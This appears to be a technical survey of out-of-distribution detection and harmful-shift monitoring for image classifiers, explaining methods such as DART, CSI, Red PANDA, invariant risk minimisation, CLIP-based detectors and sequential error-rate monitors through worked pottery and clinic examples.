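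### Training for both aims

A more direct test is to train for both aims together. Zhu and Zhang describe a method by Bai and colleagues (2023) that does this with unlabelled pictures from the place where the model will work, which include both new objects and known objects in a new style. The method trains the model to reject the new objects and recognise the known ones. With these pictures, nobody has to guess what the outliers will look like. Zhu and Zhang object that the method never rejects a known object, so when the model mistakes a dog in fog for a cat, the user gets "cat" without a warning.

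Like Guérin and colleagues, Zhu and Zhang want a system to accept only the pictures that its classifier gets right. They freeze the original network and train two small additions to it, called low-rank adapters. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

z = Wx + BAx

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If matrix A reduces the input to 4 numbers and matrix B expands them back to 1,000, the two matrices have only 8,000 weights between them. Zhu and Zhang fill A with random numbers and train only B, which halves the number of weights to train.

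They train one adapter with outlier exposure and the other with AugMix. AugMix makes two randomly altered copies of each training picture and penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and the two copies. To calculate the penalty, it averages the three sets of probabilities and measures how far each set is from that average. With only two categories, the penalty is zero if the network gives "dog" 90% for all three versions, and 0.19 if it gives 90%, 90% and 30%.

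This penalty trains the network to be equally confident about a picture and its altered copies. The graded rule requires this for mild alterations, because they should hardly change accuracy. But if an alteration made the dog unrecognisable, the penalty would push the network to be too confident about the altered copy or not confident enough about the original. How well the AugMix adapter follows the graded rule therefore depends on which alterations the developer chooses.

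Once both adapters are trained, a weighted average combines them:

adapter = (1 − α) × AugMix adapter + α × outlier adapter

Here α is a setting between 0 and 1 that the user can change without retraining the model. A driving system might use a low α in snow, where it mostly sees known objects in poor conditions, and a higher one in the countryside, where it might encounter animals missing from its training set. Zhu and Zhang report that the combination detects failures well when both kinds of shift occur together, but they provide the setting because they expect a trade-off between rejecting different kinds of failure. Someone must also decide which kind is more likely, and both can occur at once, as when a car encounters an unfamiliar animal in the snow.

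### When known and unknown objects change together

Detectors that compare each picture with the original training data can fail badly when a condition such as fog affects both known and unknown objects. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied all 15 corruptions at their strongest level to ImageNet pictures and to pictures from unfamiliar collections. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.806 on clean pictures to 0.263, so it usually scored the damaged known objects as more suspicious than the damaged unknown ones.

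Their method, DART, doesn't use the training data. It keeps two reference points among the network's features, one for known objects and one for unknown ones, and updates them as pictures arrive:

1. In the first batch, it divides the pictures into two groups by their maximum softmax probability and averages the features in each group to get the two reference points.
2. In each later batch, it scores every picture by its distances, d, from the two points, with score = 1 − d(known) / (d(known) + d(unknown)).
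3. It uses these scores to divide the new batch in two, leaves out extreme pictures, and moves each reference point part of the way towards the new average of its group.

The final score averages results from several layers because blur and noise disturb different layers. The method also regularly checks whether the two points have changed places, and swaps them if they have.

A one-dimensional example shows why updating the points helps. The known point is at 0, the unknown point is at 8 and a picture of a dog is at 2. The dog's distances from the points are 2 and 6, so its score is 0.75 and it looks familiar. If fog moves all features up by 5, the dog is at 7. Its distances from the old points are 7 and 1, so its score falls to 0.125. Updating the points to 5 and 13 restores the distances to 2 and 6 and the score to 0.75.

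On the damaged ImageNet pictures, DART had an average AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.800 for the next best method. On a similar test with CIFAR-100, another method that adapts during use scored 0.836, compared with 0.777 for DART. The main tests favoured DART because half of every batch consisted of unknown objects, all from one collection. When Lee and colleagues mixed five unfamiliar collections in each batch, DART's AUROC was only 0.681. They also warn that very unequal numbers of known and unknown objects can make the reference points unstable, though a different starting procedure kept the method reliable when only 1% of the pictures were unknown.

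DART shows that a detector can find new objects without flagging every known object in fog, and it doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy because it doesn't retrain the classifier. But its tests, like full-spectrum evaluation, count every known object as one to accept, even if the classifier mislabels it. The score is designed to ignore changes that affect the whole stream, so it doesn't indicate when the fog has become too thick for the classifier to identify objects. The classifier's own confidence must therefore still fall when its accuracy does, to provide that warning.

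### An experiment on the conflict

The existing tests leave the conflict unresolved because each measures only part of it. Li and colleagues measured how much one training method reduces accuracy, while DART leaves the classifier unchanged and measures only the detection of new objects. A fuller experiment would train the same network four ways: normally, with altered pictures, with outliers, and with both. It would repeat the training with several outlier sets and values of α, then test both known and new objects under five levels of corruptions absent from training.

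For each network and level, researchers would record accuracy, average confidence, how well the network detected new objects, and the total loss from errors and referrals. If every setting that improved detection also reduced accuracy on damaged pictures, robustness and detection would conflict, at least for these methods. If training with both altered pictures and outliers improved both results, the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found would be due to a flaw in one training method.

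People should also label the damaged pictures without seeing the originals. If they can still name an object that the network can't, better training might remove the network's errors, and its confidence should rise again as the errors disappear. If people can't name the object either, more training probably wouldn't help, and any model should have low confidence.

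## Who decides which differences matter, and how the model is told

A pottery workshop photographs its products as they leave the kiln. One system uses the photographs to sort mugs from bowls and plates, and another uses them to check that the mugs are the right shade of red. When a mug comes out orange, the first system should still be confident that it is a mug, but the second should flag a defect. If every mug in the training photographs was red, those photographs don't show which response is right. As with the bed in the kitchen, that depends on the task, so someone has to tell the model what the task is.

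### What familiar data can't teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* and prove that some outside information is necessary. They consider algorithms that train only on familiar data and must then classify familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, a detector h has the expected loss

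R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in is its average loss on familiar inputs and R_out its average loss on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best available detector as its training set grows. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the user considers possible.

If the user rules nothing out, detection isn't learnable. Suppose an unknown product looks exactly like the pottery's mugs, and every error has a loss of 1. If a fraction α of the products are unknown, accepting everything has an expected loss of α, and rejecting everything has an expected loss of 1 − α. It is therefore better to accept everything when 10% of the products are unknown and to reject everything when 90% are. The training photographs show only mugs, so an algorithm can't use them to distinguish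 the two cases, however many it has. If it accepts everything in both, its expected loss in the second case is 0.9, when it could have been 0.1.

Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, even though it doesn't depend on α. Suppose half the familiar mugs are glossy and half are matt. A detector that rates glossy products as more likely to be unknown has an AUROC of 0.75 if all the unknown products are glossy, and 0.25 if they are all matt. Again, the training photographs can't show which case applies.

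In both examples, some familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike. Detection can also fail without this overlap, because the algorithm chooses from a limited set of rules. Suppose the familiar mugs are 8 to 9 or 11 to 12 centimetres tall, the unfamiliar ones are 10 centimetres tall, and the detector can accept only a single range of heights. It must either accept the unfamiliar mugs or reject some familiar ones, and the better choice again depends on α. Fang and colleagues prove that any set of rules with a finite VC dimension has this kind of problem if, for every input, at least one rule rejects it, and if there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, and it is finite for most neural networks.

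Learning becomes possible if the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, and the set of rules is large enough. An algorithm can then memorise the familiar inputs and reject all others. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but there are about 10 to the power of 7,398 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so no training set would cover enough of them.

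A more useful result applies when the user limits the possible training distributions to a finite number and also limits which outliers can occur with each. Detection is then learnable if and only if the rules satisfy a compatibility condition: for each training distribution, a single rule must be almost as good as possible both on the familiar inputs and on every permitted kind of outlier. In the example with the heights, no single range satisfies this condition. But if the user knows that all unknown mugs are more than 15 centimetres tall, the range from 8 to 12 centimetres does, and the problem becomes learnable.

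Requiring one rate for all cases is strict. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

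The theorems also assume that the familiar inputs a model receives in use come from the training distribution. A red mug under a new lamp violates this assumption, so a detector that has to accept the mug needs still more information.

### Why more features can make detection worse

A developer who tries to avoid the choice by recording everything about each picture and flagging whatever is unusual will also record irrelevant features. Such features weakened the Mahalanobis distance in Li and colleagues' experiments, and *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) shows how the problem grows with the number of features.

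In their mathematical model, each of d attributes follows N(0,1), and anomalies differ from normal inputs only by a shift in the first attribute. The detector flags inputs that are far from the centre. It flags a larger share of anomalies than of normal inputs, but for large d this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Suppose the shift is 3 standard deviations and the detector flags 5% of normal inputs. With only the first attribute, it catches about 85% of anomalies. With 100 attributes it catches about 16%, and with 10,000 it catches under 6%, while flagging inputs at random would catch 5%.

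Reiss and colleagues found the same pattern in a small medical dataset. They fitted a nearest-neighbour detector to healthy patients and used it to find patients with diabetes. Detection improved as they added the four most relevant attributes, then got worse with each of the other four.

On photographs of faces, a detector based on nearest-neighbour distance between features from a large pretrained network detected unfamiliar people almost perfectly, but its AUROC for unfamiliar facial expressions was only 0.60. A linear classifier trained on the same features, with examples of the unfamiliar expressions, reached 0.89. The features therefore contained information about expression, but the detector gave too much weight to everything else.

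*No Free Lunch* also tested what happens when the user names the wrong attribute. It compared a network trained on labels for the attribute that would later be anomalous, a network trained on labels for a different attribute, and an ImageNet network with no such guidance. Their average AUROCs were 0.833, 0.643 and 0.762, respectively, on computer-generated cars, and 0.902, 0.760 and 0.833 on the faces. Wrong guidance was therefore worse than none on both collections, though not on photographs of celebrities, where all three networks did poorly.

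*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that no single set of features suits every task, however large the network. It recommends the smallest set that includes the anomalous attribute. This advice is useful only to someone who already has some idea of what the anomaly will be.

### Sorting alterations into harmless and anomalous

In *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), the user tells the model which differences matter by sorting changes to a picture into two groups. The default list treats cropping, horizontal flips, colour changes and conversion to grey as harmless, and rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as anomalous.

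The network learns to give a picture and its harmlessly altered copies similar features, and to give different features to rotated copies and to other pictures. With one harmless copy and one rotated copy, the loss is

−ln( exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) )

Here s₁ is the similarity between the picture and its harmless copy, s₂ is the similarity between the picture and its rotated copy, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5 and s₁ = 0.9, reducing s₂ from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.06. A second task trains the network to recognise which rotation a picture has received. The detector then compares a new picture's features with those of the nearest training picture.

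Tack and colleagues trained networks on one CIFAR-10 category at a time and tested how well they detected images from the other nine. The average AUROC was 0.879 without rotation, 0.943 when rotation was classified as anomalous, and 0.765 when it was classified as harmless. The same alteration could therefore improve or worsen detection, depending on how the user classified it.

One suggestion is to choose the anomalous alterations by measuring how easily a network trained without them detects each one. Rotation was the easiest to detect and also the most useful. But an alteration can be easy to detect without mattering to the task. The best choice also varied with the data. For pictures of textures, which look much the same at any angle, treating rotated images as anomalous made detection worse, and treating noisy ones as anomalous worked better.

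The pottery could keep the default treatment of colour as harmless for sorting products, but that default would train a network inspecting the glaze to ignore the defect it should find. For inspection, the pottery would have to move changes of hue to the anomalous group, and it should probably move rotation to the harmless group if mugs arrive at any angle. Some defects, such as a hairline crack, are harder to imitate by altering a picture.

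### Labelling what to ignore

In *Red PANDA* (2022), Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen argue that people can rarely name every attribute that might be anomalous, but often know some that aren't. In their example, a system that looks for traffic violations may flag a woman who drives a bus lawfully if all the bus drivers in its training videos are men. The operator can prevent this by naming gender as an attribute to ignore.

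The user labels every training picture with its value of the unwanted attribute, such as the camera angle. The method groups the pictures by that label and trains the network to spread each group's features evenly over the same space, which should make the groups' features hard to tell apart. A second network learns to reconstruct each picture from its features and label, which encourages the first network to preserve everything except the labelled attribute in the features. A nearest-neighbour detector then uses these features.

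To test this, Cohen and colleagues removed some combinations of object and camera angle from the training data. A detector should accept a familiar object at an angle new to that object, but flag a new object. On a collection of photographed toys, an ordinary pretrained network separated unfamiliar combinations from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.819, where the ideal was chance level, 0.5. The new method lowered this to 0.581. The AUROC for separating new objects from unfamiliar combinations rose from 0.768 to 0.943.

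The method worked less well when the groups were very different. In a collection of photographs and sketches of shoes, it still tended to flag familiar shoe types in an unfamiliar medium (AUROC 0.711). Cohen and colleagues also expect it to work less well when the groups share few kinds of object, and warn that such methods do worse on ordinary photographs than on artificial or carefully selected ones.

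Matching whole groups can also pair the wrong objects. Suppose half the pictures under each of two lamps show mugs and half show bowls. The features of the two groups would match if each object looked similar under both lamps, but they would also match if mugs under one lamp resembled bowls under the other, and vice versa. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that matching the groups doesn't guarantee the right pairing, though they say it often works in practice.

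To sort products, the pottery would label each one's hue and set the method to remove hue. This requires mugs, bowls and plates in overlapping ranges of colour. If all mugs were red and all bowls blue, removing colour could also remove much of what distinguishes the two. To inspect the glaze, the pottery would label the lamp instead of the hue.

### Starting from another task

Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, supply the information through a network that has already learned another task, such as naming the objects in ImageNet. They then train it to separate normal pictures from a collection of outliers, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights:

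loss on normal pictures and outliers + α‖θ − θ₀‖²

θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the new ones. The penalty is meant to preserve features that the normal pictures don't need but that might reveal a future anomaly.

Two of their experiments used the same collection of photographs of a robot arm holding an object, but one treated colour as relevant and the other treated it as a nuisance. In the experiment where colour was relevant, the normal object was a red cone, and the anomalies were a blue cone, a red cube and a larger red cone. The table gives the AUROC for each change.

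| Training | Blue | Cube | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures only | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| With outliers, no penalty | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.177 |
| With outliers and penalty | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.881 |

All three networks started from the same ImageNet weights, but the one trained only on normal pictures rated the anomalies as more normal than the red cone. The other two also trained on outliers, which included green, white and brown objects but no blue ones, and this was enough to make them treat an unfamiliar colour as a sign of an anomaly.

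In the second experiment, cones were normal and cubes anomalous, whatever their colour. The outliers now had other shapes but no additional colours. The network with the penalty was best at detecting cubes in colours missing from the normal pictures, especially when the normal pictures had few colours. Both experiments used the same starting weights, so the information about whether colour mattered must have come from the normal pictures and outliers, much as outlier exposure specifies a task by example.

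This approach also did well on Ahmed and Courville's test, which holds out one CIFAR-10 category at a time. Its average precision was 74.6%, compared with 41.6% for the best earlier result. The comparison favors the new method because ImageNet contains many kinds of dog, cat, ship and truck, so the network had probably seen objects like the held-out ones. The choice of outliers also mattered a lot. In a related test with one normal category, replacing outliers from CIFAR-100 with images of house numbers reduced the average AUROC from 0.991 to 0.798.

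The pottery could provide outliers with unfamiliar shapes in the usual colours for a model that sorts products. A model that inspects the glaze would need mugs of the usual shape in several wrong colours. The typical error is to miss a change that neither the earlier task nor the outliers cover.

### Declaring the differences between sources irrelevant

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as hospitals or factories. The user doesn't name the irrelevant factors, but declares that the right rule is the same in every environment. The algorithm looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same, and minimises

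Σ over environments e of [ R(e) + λ · (slope of R(e) at w = 1)² ]

R(e) is the loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the classifier's logits. If changing w slightly would reduce the loss in some environment, the classifier is too confident or not confident enough there, and the training objective penalizes it.

Suppose colour correctly predicts whether a product is a mug or a bowl 80% of the time in one factory and 90% in another, while a blurry outline is right 75% of the time in both. A classifier that uses colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first factory and underconfident in the second. Its total loss over the two factories is 0.85, compared with 1.12 for a classifier that uses the outline with 75% confidence, so ordinary training selects the colour classifier. With λ = 100, the penalty raises the colour classifier's total to 2.35 and adds nothing to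 the outline classifier's, so training selects the outline classifier instead. If a third factory reverses the colours, the outline will still be right 75% of the time.

The method fails if an irrelevant feature has the same relation to the label in every training environment. If surgeons in every hospital mark melanomas with ink equally often, for example, the algorithm won't reject ink as a sign of melanoma. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that even a simple linear problem may need more environments than there are irrelevant factors, and that with non-linear data the method can fail badly on inputs unlike those in training. In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, if carefully tuned, did about as well as methods of this kind on standard image collections.

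To sort products, the pottery would need labelled pictures from factories that differ in which colours go with which products. To inspect the glaze, it would need pictures of good and defective mugs under several lamps. Either set would produce a classifier that relies on more stable features, but the pottery would still need a detector for products or defects missing from the labels.

### Naming the categories

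Words may be the easiest information to supply. CLIP is a vision-language model trained on pictures paired with text. It turns the phrase "a photo of a mug" and a photograph into lists of numbers, and measures how similar the lists are. To make a classifier, the user only has to name the categories. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant, about 100, and applies softmax to turn them into probabilities. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "mug" and 0.25 to "bowl", the scaled values are 28 and 25, so "mug" gets a probability of about 95%.

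*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such classifiers detect new categories. The tests included textures and satellite pictures, which differ from the everyday objects that CLIP recognises best. One detector used only the names of the known categories. Another, NegLabel, also used words with very different meanings as examples of what else the picture might show. The ensemble in the table is the paper's own method, which averages the probabilities from CLIP, an ordinary classifier and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. The table gives the AUROC for new categories similar to the known ones.

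| Known categories | Names only | Names and unrelated words | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 0.689 | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| Textures | 0.618 | 0.550 | 0.794 |
| Satellite pictures | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.925 |

The extra words helped with everyday objects but made detection worse for textures and satellite pictures. A likely reason is that words with very different meanings don't help to separate one texture from another. CLIP also classified only 55.8% of the known textures correctly, so it often failed to connect the names with the pictures. With names only, a larger version of CLIP raised the AUROC on textures from 0.618 to just 0.659. The ensemble did much better because it used labelled pictures, which were more useful.

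The ensemble was less successful at ignoring style. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues counted corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures as familiar, the ensemble's best version had an AUROC of 0.754, slightly below the 0.768 of SCALE, a detector that needs only an ordinary classifier. CLIP did make the classifier more robust, since the ensemble classified 74.3% of the familiar pictures correctly, compared with 54.4% for the ordinary classifier.

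For sorting products, the names "mug", "bowl" and "plate" would describe the task reasonably well, because they leave the colour open and colour shouldn't affect the sorting. For inspecting the glaze, the pottery could write "a red mug" and "an orange mug", but words are a poor way to specify an exact shade. A sample of the right glaze and a permitted range of measurements would be more precise.

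### Comparing the methods

| Method | Information needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted alterations | A list of harmless and anomalous changes | Ignores a defect that resembles a "harmless" change |
| Labels for what to ignore | The value of the unwanted attribute in every training picture | Loses relevant information that goes with that attribute |
| Transfer from another task | A pretrained network and suitable outliers | Misses changes that neither of them covers |
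| Several environments | Labelled data grouped by source | Keeps a misleading clue that is stable in every source |
| Category names | Words for the known categories | Confuses categories that the model doesn't connect with their names |

Even a correct description of the task may not be enough if the picture lacks the necessary evidence. In the inspection task, a wrong glaze, which is a defect, can change the mug's pixels in the same way as a new lamp, which is a nuisance. Suppose a good mug reflects 20% of green light and a defective one reflects 30%. A new lamp that gives off 50% more green light makes the good mug look exactly like the defective one under the old lamp, since 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30. No method in the table can use these pixels to tell whether the glaze or the lamp changed.

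A grey card beside the mug would solve the problem. If the card reflects 50% of all light, its green value is 0.50 under the old lamp and 0.75 under the new one. Dividing the mug's value by the card's gives 0.40 for the good mug under either lamp and 0.60 for the defective one. So the pottery has to specify what matters and also collect the measurements needed to detect it.

### Designer, expert or data

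At present, the designer of the method often decides by default which differences matter. Using *CSI* with its original list of augmentations means treating colour changes as harmless, and starting from an ImageNet network means accepting features that favour object categories over facial expressions. These choices suit the usual benchmarks, but the designer may know nothing about the user's subject, such as glazes or melanomas.

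A domain expert knows more about the task. A dermatologist can say that colour matters for diagnosing melanoma and that ink doesn't. But knowing this about the disease isn't enough to predict how a classifier will respond to ink. Ink raised the false alarm rate of a commercial classifier even though dermatologists knew to ignore it. Experts are also unlikely to think of every irrelevant change, and the results with wrong labels suggest that giving the network a wrong instruction can do more harm than giving it none.

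Data can reveal such mistakes. Photographing the same moles with and without ink shows whether the ink changes the classifier's answers, and data from several hospitals can show that a clue is unreliable. But data can't determine the system's purpose. Cohen and colleagues note that operators may want to exclude an attribute for legal or moral reasons, even if it helps predict the label.

The best division of labour is probably for the expert to specify which differences matter, the designer to turn this into training instructions, and tests on new data to check whether the model follows them. Where the expert is unsure, the losses from the two possible mistakes can guide the choice. Suppose that treating an irrelevant hue as important would cause 300 needless inspections, with a loss of 1 each, while ignoring a relevant hue would let 50 defective mugs through, with a loss of 10 each. If p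 is the probability that hue matters, the detector should take it into account when

500 × p > 300 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 37.5%. False alarms also have the advantage that the inspector sees them and can correct the instruction, whereas a defect that the system accepts may go unnoticed. But the same reasoning can't justify including every doubtful attribute, because each one makes the others harder to detect.

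An experiment could test whether a designer, an expert or an algorithm produces the best instructions. The designer and the expert would each write instructions for several tasks, including two that use the same photographs, and the algorithm would derive its own from the training data alone. Researchers would train the same network with each set. Another team would then choose the changes for the test, so that nobody could write instructions to suit them. The researchers would compare errors, needless referrals and labelling costs. If the expert's instructions did best even on changes the expert hadn't anticipated, that would be a good case for giving experts the final say. If the algorithm's instructions did as well as the expert's on most tasks but failed on the two that share photographs, experts might need to specify only the purpose of each task, and the algorithm could derive the list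 of irrelevant changes from the data.

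## Can harmful shifts be told from harmless ones without labels?

A clinic that starts taking patients from another town will want to know whether the classifier it uses to diagnose patients from photographs still works, usually before anyone has confirmed the new diagnoses. Suppose the classifier misdiagnoses 2% of one group of patients and 20% of another. When the first group makes up 90% of patients, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If the mix changes to 50/50, the error rate rises to 11%. If the classifier had misdiagnosed 3.8% of each group, the same change in mix would not have affected the error rate. The photographs could change by the same amount either way, so a two-sample test would detect a shift in both cases.

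With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the first change is harmful and the second is benign. Neither makes any individual patient harder to diagnose. A classifier that was 98% confident about the first group and 80% confident about the second can keep those figures, and the clinic will refer more patients. But a classifier that gave every patient 96.2% should now give 89%, which is below the 90% needed to answer when an error is ten times as bad as a referral. So a change in the whole stream should lower confidence in individual answers only if the model's confidence didn't already distinguish the groups.

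### Estimating the damage from old labels

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give an exact formula for the damage. Let r be how common a kind of case is now, divided by how common it was before, and let e be 1 if the classifier gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

rise in error rate = average of (r − 1) × e over the old cases

In the example, r is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the first group and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the second. The first group contributes 0.9 × 0.02 × (−0.44) = −0.8 points and the second 0.1 × 0.20 × 4 = 8 points, which gives the rise of 7.2 points. Cases the classifier gets right contribute nothing, so if a shift only replaces some correctly diagnosed patients with other correctly diagnosed patients, the error rate stays the same, however different the new photographs look.

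The clinic can do this calculation without any new diagnoses. If it has 1,000 old labelled cases, 100 of them from the second group, it can estimate the new error rate as 11%, give or take about 2 points. This estimate is valid only if each group still has its old error rate, every new patient belongs to a group with labelled cases, and someone has divided the patients into the right groups. If patients from a third group arrive, the old labels provide no information about that group's error rate.

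### When the right answers change

The calculation also fails under concept shift. Suppose pathologists redefine melanoma, so that 10% of lesions get a different diagnosis. The new definition doesn't affect the photographs or the classifier's outputs, so a monitor that receives only these will raise an alarm as often as it would have without the change, whatever algorithm it uses. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it has a 5% chance of catching the change.

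Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this limit by swapping the labels of new batches and leaving the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points across ten datasets. On nine of them, their monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, it rose to 0.79 because their sampling had also slightly changed the inputs.

A label-free monitor therefore always relies on an assumption about how inputs relate to correct answers.

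### Tracking errors with a few labels

Labels remove the need for that assumption, and a clinic may not need many. Suppose it checks the diagnoses of 200 randomly chosen patients and raises an alarm if at least 15 are wrong. The chance of a false alarm is about 1% when the true error rate is 3.8%. If the rate rises to 11%, the check has about a 96% chance of detecting the change, whether the cause is a new mix of patients, a new camera or a new definition.

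Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A clinic that ran a separate test with a 5% false alarm rate on each of 100 independent batches would have a 99.4% chance of at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a sequential test in 2022 that avoids this problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps.

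First, the developer measures the error rate on n labelled cases before deployment and adds a margin, which gives an upper bound U on the true rate. One suitable margin is

√(ln(1/δ₁) / 2n)

where δ₁ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low. Second, as labelled cases arrive, the monitor computes a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment. This bound has to hold at every moment at once, except with probability δ₂, so looking at it every day does no harm. Third, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as

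L > U + tolerance

The chance that it ever raises an alarm without a harmful shift is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This holds for any model and any change in the data over time.

With 10,000 labelled cases, an observed error rate of 3.8% and δ₁ = 5%, the margin is 1.2 points. With a tolerance of 3 points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds 8%. With only 1,000 labelled cases, the margin would be 3.9 points and the alarm threshold 10.7%, so the monitor would take very long to confirm a rise to 11%.

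The test can also be slow because it tracks the average error rate since deployment. If the error rate jumps from 3.8% to 11% after 1,000 patients, the average takes about 700 more patients to pass 6.8%, the threshold for a harmful shift. Zhang and colleagues accept this delay because they want to detect lasting damage, and they cite other methods for detecting sudden rises.

Their own extension combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. A helper model labels all the cases, and the monitor measures how often the classifier disagrees with those labels. It then estimates the error rate as

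error on labelled cases + η × (disagreement on unlabelled cases − disagreement on labelled cases)

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 10% of the labelled cases, and disagrees with the helper on 7% of the labelled cases and 8% of the unlabelled ones. With η = 1, the estimate is 10% + 8% − 7% = 11%. A poor helper doesn't bias the estimate, because its mistakes affect both disagreement rates equally on average. A good helper makes the estimate less variable, so the lower bound rises sooner. The monitor sets η from earlier batches, which preserves the guarantee.

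Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The true error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for the original test, so the unlabelled pictures cut the delay by about a fifth. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The monitors were set to allow a total false alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a clinic.

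The labelled cases must also be a random sample of current cases. Clinics mostly take biopsies of suspicious lesions, so a monitor that used only biopsy results could badly misjudge the error rate over all patients.

### Predicting the errors

In 2024, Amoukou and colleagues replaced the labels with the output of a second model trained to predict the classifier's errors. They used labelled data to choose a threshold for a "high" predicted error, then applied the sequential test to the predictions.

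This works well for the change of mix. If the second model has learned that the classifier often fails on the second group, the share of patients with a high predicted error rises from about 10% to about 50%, which triggers the alarm. If the classifier is equally accurate on both groups, the second model has no basis for predicting more errors in one than the other, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

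But the second model learned from old errors, so the errors it predicts may hardly change if a new camera makes the classifier fail on patients it used to diagnose correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that the false alarm guarantees of label-free methods depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to check, and that these methods typically need many samples.

### Betting that nothing has changed

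Prinster and colleagues (2025) developed weighted conformal martingales, which correct for some harmful shifts instead of raising an alarm. An ordinary conformal martingale first gives each labelled case a score for how badly the model's prediction fits the label. It then computes a p-value, the share of cases so far with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

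The monitor then bets that the p-values will be low. It might start with 1 unit of money, multiply it by 1.5 whenever the p-value is below 0.5, and halve it otherwise. These multipliers average 1, so the money doesn't grow on average if nothing has changed. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. If errors become common, so do low p-values, and the money grows. Twelve low p-values in a row would turn 1 unit into about 130, which is enough for an alarm.

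The weighted version first corrects for changes in the inputs. In the clinic, it would count each old case from the first group 0.56 times and each from the second group 5 times. Scores within each group are distributed as before, so weighting makes the p-values evenly spread again, and the monitor raises no alarm even though the error rate has nearly tripled.

The alarm is designed to stay silent here because the same weights let the system adjust its stated uncertainty to the new mix, for example by giving a longer list of possible diagnoses. It is meant for changes that weighting can't correct, such as new definitions or patients unlike any in the old data. A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps to tell these two causes apart. A clinic that wants fewer errors as well as accurate uncertainty estimates would still need another monitor for the change of mix. The main martingale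 also needs labels and estimated weights.

### Training another model to disagree

Disagreement tests need no labels from the new batch. They check whether another model can fit the old data but disagree with the classifier on the new batch. If it can, the old data don't determine the right answer for some of the new batch, which, on the fourth view, is a reason for lower confidence.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main quantity. Take a critic, a second model trained to contradict the classifier. Its disagreement discrepancy is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the classifier, minus the same share for old inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg used this in 2023 to bound the error on new data. If a perfect labeller were the critic, its disagreements would be exactly the classifier's errors, so its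 discrepancy would be the rise in the error rate. If the strongest critic has at least as large a discrepancy as the perfect labeller, then

new error rate ≤ old error rate + largest discrepancy

For example, if the old error rate is 4% and the strongest critic disagrees on 3% of old inputs and 12% of new ones, the new error rate is at most 13%. The bound doesn't hold under concept shift, because no single labeller can then label both the old and new data correctly.

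Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, tests for harmful shifts by training a small ensemble to match the training labels while disagreeing with the classifier on the new batch. It does the same with batches of held-out familiar data, and raises an alarm if the ensemble disagrees much more on the new batch. Matching the training labels takes priority because disagreement on the new batch has a weight of only about 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Contradicting the classifier on the whole batch therefore improves the training objective only about as much as one training mistake worsens it.

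A strong critic can show that errors are possible, but not that they have happened. For instance, a critic could label the cow on sand "camel" and set off the alarm even if the classifier had correctly labeled it "cow".

Counting disagreements gives no gradient, so these methods train critics by minimising a smooth substitute. Marchant and colleagues prove that minimising the substitutes used in Detectron and in Rosenfeld and Garg's method can produce the wrong critic, even with unlimited data.

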